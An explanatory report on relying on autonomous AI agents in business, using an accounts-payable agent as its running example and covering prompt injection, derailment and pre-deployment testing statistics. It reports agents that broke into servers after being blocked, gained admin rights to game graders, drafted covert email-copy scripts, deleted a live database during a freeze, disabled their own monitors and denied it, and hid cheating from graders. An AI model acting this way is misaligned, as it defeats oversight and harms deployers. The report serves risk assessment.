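# Trusting autonomous AI agents in companies: opacity, the limits of sandboxing and the risk of derailment

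## What a company's agent is and what trusting it means

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop, where it chooses actions, receives the results and continues until the task ends. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle paperwork such as supplier invoices. The model is usually a large language model, a program that generates text one small piece at a time. It can only produce text, so it needs other software to carry out the actions specified in the text, such as searching a database or sending a payment.

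That other software, called the harness, supplies the model's instructions, carries out its actions and enforces rules. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes a practical agent as a model operating inside a harness. The provider is the company that supplies the model or the agent, and the deployer is the company that puts it to work. The provider usually knows more than the deployer about the model but less about the work.

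### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the steps for Codex, OpenAI's software agent. Other agents follow much the same pattern.

1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive. It includes standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request.
2. The model generates text from this context. The result is either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request that the harness do something, such as run code or send a payment.
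3. If the model has produced a tool call, the harness carries it out.
4. The harness adds the tool call and its result to the context and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call.

A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish, including all its tool calls. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user, and each one lengthens the context. Models can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so when the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter account of what has happened so far. The model loses any detail missing from this account unless it looks it up again.

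Many models also write text, which researchers call the chain of thought, as they work towards an answer or action. In Codex, the harness receives a summary of this text and an encrypted version that OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

An agent's closing message is only more text from the model. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine. Similarly, a payment agent may end a run with "invoice paid", but the bank's records are the evidence of payment.

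### An accounts-payable agent

Accounts payable is the part of a company that pays its suppliers. Before paying, staff normally compare the supplier's invoice with the purchase order and the record of what arrived, a check called three-way matching. Internal auditors at the University of Toledo, for instance, check whether the vendor, quantity, price and payment terms agree across the documents.

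Agents for this work already exist. Microsoft's Payables Agent monitors an email inbox for PDF invoices, extracts the data, matches the vendor and drafts purchase documents for a person to review, according to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*. Microsoft scheduled a preview of three-way matching for January 2026, including cases where the vendor's invoice has no unique order reference. Some designs also handle payment, such as the one in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026), which includes separate agents for capturing invoices, validating them and executing payments.

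Suppose one agent handles a company's invoices from receipt to payment. A furniture supplier emails an invoice for forty chairs at $120 each, a total of $4,800. The model's context contains the company's payment instructions, the list of tools and the new email. The model generates a tool call to open the attachment, and the harness adds the invoice text to the context. The next tool call searches the purchase orders and returns an approved order for forty chairs at that price. Another finds a delivery record for forty chairs. The model then generates a tool call to pay $4,800, the harness passes it to the payment system, and the run ends with a short message to the finance team.

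The agent's scope is the set of actions and systems the company has authorised for the task. Here, the agent might be authorised to pay invoices of up to $10,000 that match an approved order and a delivery, and to refer everything else to a clerk. Its permissions are the actions that business systems will accept from its account. Permissions and scope can differ. If the payment system would accept a $50,000 payment from that account, the agent has permission to make a payment outside its scope.

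Derailment means that an agent pursues an aim or uses a means outside its scope, whether or not an attacker is involved. If the delivery record for the chairs were missing and the agent created one to complete the match, it would have derailed, even if all forty chairs were in the warehouse.

### How the agent differs from a fixed script

Ordinary accounting software can match invoices too. In Microsoft's *Examples* of matching policies, the controller of a fictional company requires matching in all its legal entities so that staff can trace goods that disappeared or never arrived. A programmer can write such a policy as a fixed rule, which returns the same result every time it is applied to the same documents with the same settings.

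In an agent, the model decides which steps to take as it works on a task. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines agents this way, contrasting them with software that follows "a fixed script". In its example, an agent is submitting receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent might stop and ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy before trying again, a step that no programmer wrote in advance for that receipt.

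The same input can also lead to different actions. A model produces text by sampling, drawing each piece from a probability distribution over possible continuations. The model's output and the result of each tool call are added to the context, and the next output depends on all of it, so a small difference early in a run can grow. In one run the model might search for the chair order by supplier name and find two orders, and in another it might search by order number and find one. Even without random sampling, runs could differ because the records that the tools return change from day to day.

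Finally, text that the agent reads can change what it does. The company's instructions and the supplier's invoice reach the model in the same context. Codex labels some parts of the context as higher priority, but the labels only indicate how much weight the model should give the text. They do not physically separate instructions from data. In a prompt injection, the agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. An invoice agent is exposed to this because outsiders write the invoices. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such text and monitors for attacks, but still describes its combined safeguards as "not a guarantee".

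Text can mislead an agent even without an attacker. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of an agent processing a $45,000 consulting invoice. Its written procedure is out of date and allows the standard process for invoices under $50,000, while the current policy requires a procurement review above $25,000. The agent looks up the vendor record, which shows that this vendor requires procurement review, and the order record, which shows that procurement approval is pending. It nevertheless concludes that the vendor is "good to proceed" and that the invoice passes the three-way match. A fixed script with the old threshold would have made the same mistake, but someone reading the script could see that it never checks the review field. An agent has the field in its context, and whether it acts on it may vary from one run to the next.

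### Why code review and a specification assure less

A programmer reviewing ordinary payment software can read the rules it will follow. She can also read an agent's harness, but much of it is the loop and the list of tools. The decision to pay comes from the model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules. Reading the harness therefore does little to reduce opacity, which is the inability of those responsible to tell why an agent acted or to predict what it will do.

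A specification has a similar weakness. Programmers turn the specification of ordinary software into code, which then runs as written. For an agent, the specification often consists of instructions in the context, which the model may or may not follow. Anthropic gives the example of a harness that instructs the agent never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation. A company could instead write code in the harness that blocks any submission until the user has confirmed, and this check would apply whatever text the model generates. Zhou and colleagues recommend moving permissions and policies out of the instructions and into explicit rules that the harness enforces.

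The deployer may not be able to read an agent's instructions. Microsoft sets the Payables Agent's business instructions in the agent's code, where users cannot see them, although customers choose its permissions and some of the steps it performs.

It is also possible that no one has a complete specification. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that build agents, includes a task in which the model must build an invoice reviewer. The model isn't given the rule for flagging invoices and has to learn it by questioning the customer, and the examples available to it omit several types of fault. Many real finance departments probably work in a similar way, with part of the rule known only to experienced staff.

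Review is still useful for the parts that do not depend on the model. For example, it can show that the harness logs every payment and that the payment tool rejects amounts over the limit.

### Trust as reliance

Research on trust in machines long predates AI agents. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. For example, a pilot may trust the autopilot and still fly by hand.

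A company trusts its invoice agent to the extent that it lets the agent pay suppliers without a person redoing the work, whatever its managers feel about the agent. Trust in this sense means reliance, and it comes in degrees. A company that has the agent draft payments for a clerk to check relies on it less than one that lets the agent pay suppliers directly. In McKinsey's *Trust in the age of agents*, Rich Isenberg, a partner at the consultancy, describes giving software this kind of agency as "a transfer of decision rights".

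This usage is broader than some. Lee and See quote a widely used definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that party". On that definition, supervision and spending limits would be alternatives to trust. But a company deciding whether to let an agent pay invoices has to consider the supervision and limits in place as well as its opinion of the agent.

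Warranted trust is reliance that matches the evidence. Lee and See use the term "calibration" for the match between trust and a machine's capabilities. Overtrust leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers.

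*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) adds that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the system's ability to do the job could change the trust. The paper's counterexample is a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. If the model is good, no harm follows, but the user would have trusted a bad one just as much. A company can apply the same test by asking whether anyone would notice and cut back the agent's authority if it began paying twice as many wrong invoices. If not, the company's reliance does not rest on evidence, however well the agent works.

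Jacovi and colleagues also hold that trust needs an explicit contract, a statement of what the system is supposed to do. "Handles invoices well" is too vague. If 3 invoices in 60 were faulty, an agent that approved everything would be right 95 percent of the time but catch none of the faults. *AppSci-Bench* scores the share of faulty invoices caught separately from overall accuracy, because a missed fault is the costly error in this work. Keeping suppliers' bank details confidential would be a separate contract, and accuracy figures are no evidence that an agent fulfils it.

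### The model, the harness and the whole arrangement

A company can trust the model, the harness or the whole arrangement, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others. Trusting the model means relying on the text it generates, such as its judgement that an invoice matches an order. Trusting the harness means relying on software to carry out tool calls correctly, enforce its limits and keep a record. The whole arrangement also includes the tools, permissions, business systems and people who check the work.

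Most of the evidence that providers publish is about models, but an agent's actions depend on the whole arrangement of model, harness, tools and environment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites several studies which found that models are often more likely to comply with harmful requests when they run as agents than when they run as chatbots. A good safety result for a chatbot is therefore weak evidence about an agent built on the same model. Anthropic also points out that even a well-trained model can be exploited through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

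Assurances about the harness need the same care. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks the agent's code can reach. Codex applies a sandbox to the tool that runs commands on the user's machine, but tools from outside suppliers do not run in it and have to enforce their own restrictions. A company told that its agent "runs in a sandbox" would need to ask which tools the sandbox covers, and in particular whether it covers the one that sends payments.

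### Three grounds for reliance

A company can have three grounds for relying on an agent: it can predict what the agent will do, watch what it does, or limit what it can damage.

People usually predict what an agent will do from its past behaviour. Jacovi and colleagues describe trust of this kind as "in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme". An agent's good record on last year's invoices is a reason to rely on it for next month's only if the two sets are alike and the test measured what the company cares about. People can also base predictions on an explanation of how the agent reaches its decisions, provided that the explanation is true and they know what sound reasoning in the task looks like. Both methods are difficult with present models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had begun to distinguish tests from real use more often,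 which makes good test results harder to interpret.

Watching an agent requires less foresight, but a person or other software must be able to recognise a bad action and stop it in time. Zhou and colleagues describe harnesses that request approval before an action, present results for review afterwards, or halt when they detect a risk signal such as an irreversible operation. Timing is crucial for payments because if a clerk finds a fraudulent invoice in the log the morning after the agent paid it, the money may already be gone.

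Limiting damage requires the least knowledge of the agent. Anthropic divides the risk of deploying agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, and argues that better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood while the possible damage grows with the agents' capabilities and access. If one payment in a thousand goes wrong and the whole sum is lost, a limit of $10,000 per payment keeps the average loss to at most $10 per payment. With a limit of $1 million, the average loss could reach $1,000. A cap on total daily payments limits the losses from payments even if nobody knows the error rate, whether the cause is an honest mistake, a prompt injection or a derailment, as long as the agent cannot get around it. The cap does not make the payments under it correct, and it does not cover other kinds of loss, such as a leak of suppliers' bank details.

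## How agents depart from their instructions

Suppose the invoice agent pays the furniture supplier $8,400 instead of $4,800. If it swapped two digits while reading the invoice, it made a plain error, because it did the assigned task by allowed means but got the amount wrong. If it invented a delivery record to complete the match, it derailed, because creating records was outside its scope. If it also backdated that record so that the auditors would not notice, it deceived the company. The remedies differ, since better document-reading software would reduce digit swaps but would not stop an agent from inventing delivery records.

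Someone with an agent's instructions and log can usually tell whether it acted outside its scope. Deception is harder to establish because it depends on why the agent took a step. An agent that reports a payment it never made may be hiding a failure, or its model may simply have generated a false sentence.

### Targets that stand in for the goal

Companies often cannot measure what they want, so they measure something close to it. For example, a company that wants satisfied customers may count good reviews. An agent trying to raise that number may find an action that does so without serving the company's goal, and it can repeat that action much faster than an employee could.

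A customer service agent granted unauthorised refunds to get positive reviews, according to Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, which summarises an article by Barbara Booth for CNBC from early 2026. Customers who receive refunds tend to leave good reviews, so the agent's ratings could improve while the company lost money. This was a derailment, but nothing in the account indicates that the agent hid the refunds.

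Booth also described a drinks manufacturer that produced too many cans because its AI system did not recognise their holiday labels. This looks more like plain error, since ordering production was presumably the system's job. The article's phrase for the danger is "silent failure at scale", meaning small errors that accumulate for weeks or months before anyone notices. Both companies are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the details or the losses.

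Sometimes it is unclear whether an agent with a narrow target has exceeded its scope. Futurism reports an example from network engineer Sayali Patil in which an agent that fixes slow connections may restart a server to speed up one connection while three other important services on it are handling heavy traffic. The agent has done its job, but the restart causes far more disruption than the original slowdown. Whether the agent derailed depends on whether the company had authorised restarts at busy times, and many companies would have no written rule about that.

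An accounts-payable team could have the same problem if it judged its agent by how many invoices the agent paid within 30 days. The agent could raise that number by approving doubtful matches instead of referring them to a clerk.

### Obstacles and impossible tasks

When a tool call fails, the agent keeps running with the error in its context. The model may report the problem or try another approach. Each failure leaves fewer obvious approaches, and the remaining ones are more likely to fall outside the agent's scope.

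In May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete. The task referred to files on Google Drive, which the agent could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After working on it at length, the agent tried unsuccessfully to get online by breaking into an internal server that supplies software packages, one of the few systems it could reach.

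OpenAI describes this episode in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another AI company's systems during a test of their hacking skills. Most companies will never run a test like that, but broken links are common in their spreadsheets.

While working on the hacking test, agents exchanged notes on a message board they had improvised without OpenAI's authorisation. Most of the tasks they discussed there appeared impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 percent, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. Agents were also more likely to take part the longer they worked on a task.

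An agent can make its own task impossible. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes a security exercise in January 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, so it could no longer reach the target. According to the Hindustan Times, the model tried to abort, failed, and then entered an outside party's system and read a user's personal information. The run began with a plain error and became a derailment when the model entered the outside system. This might not have happened if the harness had offered a working way to stop.

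Agents have also worked around obstacles on the open web. On 23 September 2026, Australian officials said that an OpenAI research agent had tried other routes after being blocked and had reached a portal for Medicare statistics, according to The Indian Express' *From Australia’s Medicare to US government websites*. The officials had no evidence that it had reached personal information. Chetan Arora, a software engineering lecturer at Monash University, told the newspaper that "persistence past a refusal" should count as a warning sign.

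A server that is down and a server that denies access can both return an error message. Retrying is sensible in the first case but may be out of scope in the second. A clerk who finds a supplier's file locked will usually know whether that is a fault or a deliberate restriction, but an agent may have nothing in its context that shows which it is.

### How training can strengthen persistence

Providers train models for agent work partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

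Suppose a model attempts a blocked task 100 times during training, and the grader checks only the finished work. In 97 attempts, the model reports that it cannot finish and scores zero. In the other three, it finds a way around the block, finishes the task and scores one. Training then makes the workarounds more likely and the honest reports less likely. Over thousands of tasks, the model could learn a general habit of looking for a way around whatever stops it.

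Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task as its designers intended. OpenAI found examples in the training of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident. One agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It used a flaw in the set-up to reach the original and copied it, and the grader rewarded the perfect match. Another agent had to publish a post with a specified time on a mock social media site, but the site had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its environment, gained administrator rights and changed the time, which also earned a reward.

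OpenAI then searched the models' chains of thought for similar behaviour. It found that, over part of one training run, the model increasingly probed its environment outside the scope of its tasks. That run contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity. Cheating in general also rose, although the vast majority of it involved finding answers on public websites or in the saved history of a piece of code.

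This behavior is hard to train away. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but at the scale of its training it cannot ensure that every task is solvable in the intended way. Customers also often want persistence and shortcuts. An employee who finds that a colleague has already solved a problem should normally use the solution, so a grader that penalized every shortcut would make the agent less useful.

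The rise could mean that rewards reinforced the behaviour, but models also become more capable during training, and the trend alone is not enough to separate the two explanations. The evidence for the rise also comes from OpenAI's own analysis. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident independently, but almost all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later, after most of this training.

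Safeguards may reduce the risk that this habit leads to derailment. The agents in the hacking test ran without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get. When OpenAI repeated the test, it found that adding its production harness and standing instructions could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These experiments were preliminary and used OpenAI's own harness, so a deployer that builds its own cannot assume the same reduction.

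### Instructions lost when the context is shortened

An instruction can be lost when the harness shortens a long context, a step developers call compaction. Suppose a clerk tells the invoice agent in the morning to hold all payments to the furniture supplier until a dispute over broken chairs is settled. By the afternoon the agent has processed 200 invoices, and the harness shortens the context to a summary that lists the invoices but omits the hold. When the next furniture invoice arrives and matches its order, the agent pays it. The payment is outside the agent's scope, although the agent followed every instruction it still had.

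A more puzzling case began with the same step. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal research model had prepared scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised address. *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes what happened. In a training run on 17 October, the agent was writing a document about health and fitness priorities when the harness shortened its context. The agent then began searching for a script about vehicle costs, which nobody had mentioned. When it found none, it assumed that a "colleague" had rebuilt the environment and began writing a program to add a hidden recipient to an email about costs. The agent never ran the scripts or sent an email, and OpenAI's automatic monitoring found the case.

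The shortened account was correct and still described the fitness document, so a lost instruction does not explain this behaviour. According to *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie* (Schock, 2026), the agent carried on even after seeing its real task, and its chain of thought referred to the recipient as an "attacker". OpenAI says it is uncertain of the cause, but the Hindustan Times quotes its suggestion that the behaviour "might be rooted in interventions involved in training models to resist prompt injections". If so, the model may have reproduced the kind of attack it was trained to recognise.

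The agent clearly derailed, since it was pursuing an aim nobody had given it. The scripts would also have hidden the copying from whoever sent the email. The plan was therefore covert, but that does not show that the model had a lasting aim of its own.

Agents also disregard instructions that are still in force. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported on X that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted the live database that his application used. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no changes, so the deletion was a derailment. Lemkin also complained that the agent had invented data, but this is weak evidence of deliberate deception because models also do that by mistake. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, reports that attention to the incident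 forced Replit to update its agent.

The same study describes a coding agent based on Google's Gemini that sent code straight to a live system, although its instructions prohibited this without the user's permission. The researchers found many such attempts and suggest that specialist coding models may have acquired an implicit goal of producing code, which they keep pursuing when a user tells them to stop. However, misunderstood instructions would also explain many of these incidents.

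### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an agent departs from its instructions by following others contained in text that somebody else wrote. A fraudster might send an invoice with a note saying the supplier's bank details have changed and the agent should update its records before paying. If the model treats the note as an instruction, it generates one tool call to change the bank details and another to pay. The payment system accepts both because they come from the agent's account, and the money goes to the fraudster.

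Many business agents search documents and websites for information, which gives outsiders more places to leave instructions that an agent might follow. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, systems that retrieve outside material are highly susceptible to prompt injection and to data poisoning, in which someone plants false or harmful material in the data a system uses.

An attack can also lead an agent to do more damage than the attacker asked for. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency project's reserves. A stranger manipulated it into making a transfer but asked for only 4 SOL, a small sum in another cryptocurrency. The agent instead sent 5.2 percent of the project's total token supply, worth about $270,000, and the token's price fell by 60 percent. The manipulation explains why the agent made a transfer, but the agent probably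 sent that much by its own mistake.

A model can also mistake its own text for an instruction. In another case in the study, Claude generated a message approving the release of a website, then released the site and deleted files in the process. It then attributed the message to the user. This had the same effect as an injection, although no attacker was involved.

A company cannot estimate the frequency of prompt injection from experience, as it can with locked files or overflows of an agent's context. Attackers choose when to strike, so a month without incidents may only mean that nobody tried, and they can change their wording after each failure.

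### Errors and aims that pass between agents

When several agents share a job, one agent's output becomes part of another's context. If one agent reads invoices, a second matches them to orders and a third pays them, a misread quantity can pass through the whole chain. If each agent is right 98 percent of the time and none catches another's mistakes, the chain gets about 94 percent of invoices right. A later agent can catch an error by checking the original invoice, but will probably repeat it if it checks only the previous agent's summary.

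Agents can also pass aims to one another. The message board in OpenAI's systems began when an agent in training could not reach a file it needed and left a note on a shared server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents came across notes like this and added their own. According to OpenAI, the circumstances behind the Hugging Face incident included messages that caused agents to deviate from their goals, along with impossible tasks and persistence.

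Training may also have contributed. OpenAI trains its models to divide work through an official collaboration tool, and believes the habit spread to situations where the tool was unavailable. In the training run it reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

In a company, agents might share a ticket queue or a folder. If one agent leaves a note there asking for a customer list, another could treat it as a legitimate request, even though no employee made it. Agents can also delegate to other agents work they are not allowed to do themselves. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that a Gemini agent got around its planning-only mode by launching a second agent that had permission to change files.

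### Signs of deception

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* rates overreach and deception on separate scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope, and deception is the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs.

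METR chose 18 of the incidents from its own tests because they seemed the most interesting, and took another 21 from documents that Anthropic published about its models. These figures therefore do not show that more than half of all derailments involve deception. A provider that disclosed less would also appear less often, regardless of how its models behaved.

OpenAI found clearer signs of deliberate deception in its review of the Hugging Face incident. Models sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating from the automated grader, and this purpose was explicit in their chains of thought. The attempts OpenAI observed did not change the logs its graders and monitors saw, and it found little evidence that the models had tried to mislead human reviewers.

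Other cases are ambiguous. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports two incidents from October 2026. In the first, OpenAI had told an agent not to send messages on a workplace chat app, and the agent switched off safety alerts that went to the security team. It may have read the instruction too literally. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" and has not determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring.

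### Counting incidents from public posts

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has tried to measure how often agents and chatbots act against their users' intentions by collecting cases that people share online. It looked for scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction. The second category is much broader, so an incident can be counted even if it involved no deception.

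Shaffer Shane and colleagues began with posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap AI model discarded clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the rest from 0 to 9 on strength of evidence. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5 and merged reports of the same event.

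| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts collected from X | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot in which misbehaviour was more plausible than ordinary error, although the evidence could be partial or the behaviour minor. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, and only 30 scored 7 or more. To check the scoring, two people rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement.

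The only incident to score 8 began when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used software library matplotlib, rejected code an agent had submitted. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not explicitly call for anything like this.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold. More capable models, wider use of agents and changes in what people report could all have contributed, and the researchers could not separate their effects.

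The monthly count of AI loss of control incidents passed 300 in July 2026, nearly double June's, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* puts the July figure at 306 and the total by August at 1,664. But the Hindustan Times quotes the Centre's rate as 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, only 8 percent above the earlier peak of 10.5 in March, so much of the apparent doubling reflects a low count in June.

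Eastern Eye reports that most of the incidents caused no significant real-world harm, but that the Centre was rating a growing proportion as more severe. The severity rating reflects the degree of deception or misalignment, so it can rise without any increase in financial losses. Some of the most damaging cases in the original study looked like mistakes. One coding agent, asked to clear a cache of temporary files, deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs and client work.

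None of these counts gives a failure rate, because nobody outside the providers knows how many runs took place. The 319 incidents in the study's last month would mean about one failure in 3,100 runs if there were a million runs, and about one in three million if there were a billion. Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.4 percent, but that only compares the incidents with the posts that passed the first screening.

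The number of failures is uncertain too. Confidentiality may prevent employees from sharing transcripts, and users may not notice failures such as an improper refund. Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore think the true number is almost certainly higher than their count, although some posts may be fake or exaggerated. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) offered a bounty for clear, reproducible cases of agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. Nine of the 295 submissions won awards, but that ratio depends on the judges' standards and the entrants' efforts, so it cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail at work.

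A deployer can calculate a rate more easily because it can count every run of its own agent. The deployer would still have to check a random sample of the runs that appeared to succeed, since an improper refund or a payment on an invented delivery record can look like a completed task.

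## What testing before deployment can and cannot show

Before trusting an agent with real money, a company can estimate how often it fails. The company might run the agent on last year's invoices in a copy of the payment system and compare each action with what the finance team now knows was correct. The simplest measure is average success, the share of runs in which the agent did the task correctly. An agent that handles 900 of 1,000 test invoices correctly has an average success of 90 percent.

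Two agents with the same average score can fail in very different ways, one at random and the other always on the same tasks.

### Success over repeated attempts

Because runs of the same task can differ, testers often repeat each task several times. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share on which it succeeds every time. If the agent's chance of success on a task is p and the attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k and every time with probability p^k. Averaging these probabilities over all the tasks gives the expected pass@k and pass^k.

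Two agents can have the same 90 percent average success rate but differ in pass^8, the chance of succeeding at a task eight times in a row, averaged across tasks. An agent that fails every task one time in ten has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or 43 percent. An agent that always fails on one task in ten and always succeeds on the rest has a pass^8 of 90 percent.

| Measure | Every task fails one time in ten | One task in ten always fails |
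|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Pass@8 | over 99.99% | 90% |
| Pass^8 | 43% | 90% |

A company could work around consistent failures more easily than random ones. If the agent always fails on invoices in foreign currencies, the company can discover this and send those invoices to a clerk. Random failures could affect any invoice, including one from a supplier that the agent has paid correctly for months.

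Pass@k is useful when someone can pick out the successful attempt and the failed ones do no harm. For example, a programmer can have an agent write four versions of a function, run the same tests on each and keep one that passes. Pass@k is not useful for invoice payments, because a finance team cannot pay the same invoice several times and then keep only the best payment.

Published results sometimes show whether a model keeps failing the same tasks or fails unpredictably. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* quotes OpenAI's figures for SRE-Bench, a test of working out how software functions without its source code. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 88.0 percent of tasks in one attempt and 99.2 percent within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 percent and 68.7 percent. If Sol had had the same chance on every task,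 four independent attempts would have solved about 96 percent of them, so its failures must have been concentrated in tasks it could rarely solve. Astra solved most of the tasks it failed at first when given more attempts. It fails less often than Sol, but its failures are harder to predict from the task.

An attacker may need only one success in many attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes prompt injection tests by the security company Gray Swan. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts per scenario would succeed was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for Sol, but a fraudster who can email invoices to a company could make more than 15.

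### Errors over many steps

Small error rates compound over a long run, as they do along a chain of agents. If an agent gets each step of a 50-step task right 99 percent of the time, its chance of getting all 50 right is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. But an agent that opens the wrong purchase order may notice that the prices don't match and search again. If it corrects four errors in five before they do damage, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent per step, and the chance of a correct result rises to about 90 percent. Errors may also cluster in a few difficult runs, such as those with badly scanned invoices, in which case more runs will be free of errors than the calculation suggests.

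An agent can recover only while it can still undo its mistake. It can replace a wrong search with a better one, but it may be unable to recall a payment. The step just before a payment can therefore matter more than the 49 steps before that one.

Some evidence suggests that agents recover well from technical faults. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced faults such as failed logins and malformed responses into agents' tools with a probability of 20 percent. Most models did almost as well as without the faults. However, a test that records only whether the agent finished the task would also count getting around a deliberate restriction as recovery.

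Multiplying the accuracies of individual steps is therefore a poor way to predict how an agent will perform. A company gets a better estimate by testing whole runs and checking how the agent reached each result.

### The rule of three

If a company tests its agent on 1,000 invoices and finds no failures, the agent may never fail, or it may fail so rarely that no failure happened to occur in those 1,000 runs.

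If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

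If an agent completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.3 percent. For a company that processes 500,000 invoices a year, that result is consistent with up to 1,500 bad payments a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a bad payment costs. Lowering the bound to 50 bad payments a year would take 30,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in the original 1,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.47 percent, or roughly 2,400 bad payments a year.

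Apollo Research tests AI models for deception. According to OpenAI, Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would miss this behaviour about 84 percent of the time, and a test of 1,000 runs would miss it about 18 percent of the time.

Apollo also ran the task 20,000 times with prompts explaining the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra produced no false labels. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015 percent on the rate of false labels under those conditions. Without the explanation, the rate was more than ten times that bound with the same model and task, so the bound holds only for conditions like those in the test.

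### Benchmarks of business tasks

Many companies will see a provider's benchmark results before they run their own tests. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets people compare models.

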